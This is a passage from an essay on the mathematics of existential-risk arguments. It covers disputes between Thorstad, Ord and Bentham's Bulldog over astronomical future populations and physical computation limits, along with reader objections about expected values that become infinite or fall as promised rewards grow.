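This reply covers the chance of preventing the catastrophe but not the chance that a vast future follows. If most of the expected lives come from the top of a wide range, as in the example with 19 orders of magnitude, the argument still depends on the small probability of a future that large. The restricted estimate largely avoids this problem because it excludes space settlement and digital people. An argument for AI safety based on 10^14 lives therefore does not assume that star-sized computers will be built, though it still relies on a judgement about the danger from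 AI.

Ord thought a different criticism would be better than Thorstad's. He suggested that the published totals might be roughly right as averages, but depend so much on the extreme end of the range that people should hesitate to compare options by averages.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts the reliance on extreme outcomes and concludes that 10^52 lives is far too low. Some undiscovered technology might double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, or create infinitely many. Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10^120 operations would rule this out for minds like ours, since it allows about 10^93 lives at Bostrom's 10^27 operations per life. But the physics behind any such limit could be wrong. If a person gives that possibility a small fixed probability, a large enough imagined future beyond the limit adds more to the average number of lives than all the outcomes within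 it, so the limit can't keep that average within bounds.

Two readers objected in the comments on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. One noted that promised rewards commonly become less believable as they grow, so that their expected value falls, and saw no reason to exempt astronomical rewards. Bentham's Bulldog had argued in the post that any doubt about such a pattern leaves the expected value enormous. The other reader pointed out that if one action has infinite expected value, so does every alternative, because some chance of an infinite future remains whatever anyone does. Expected value then gives no reason to choose extinction prevention over bednets.
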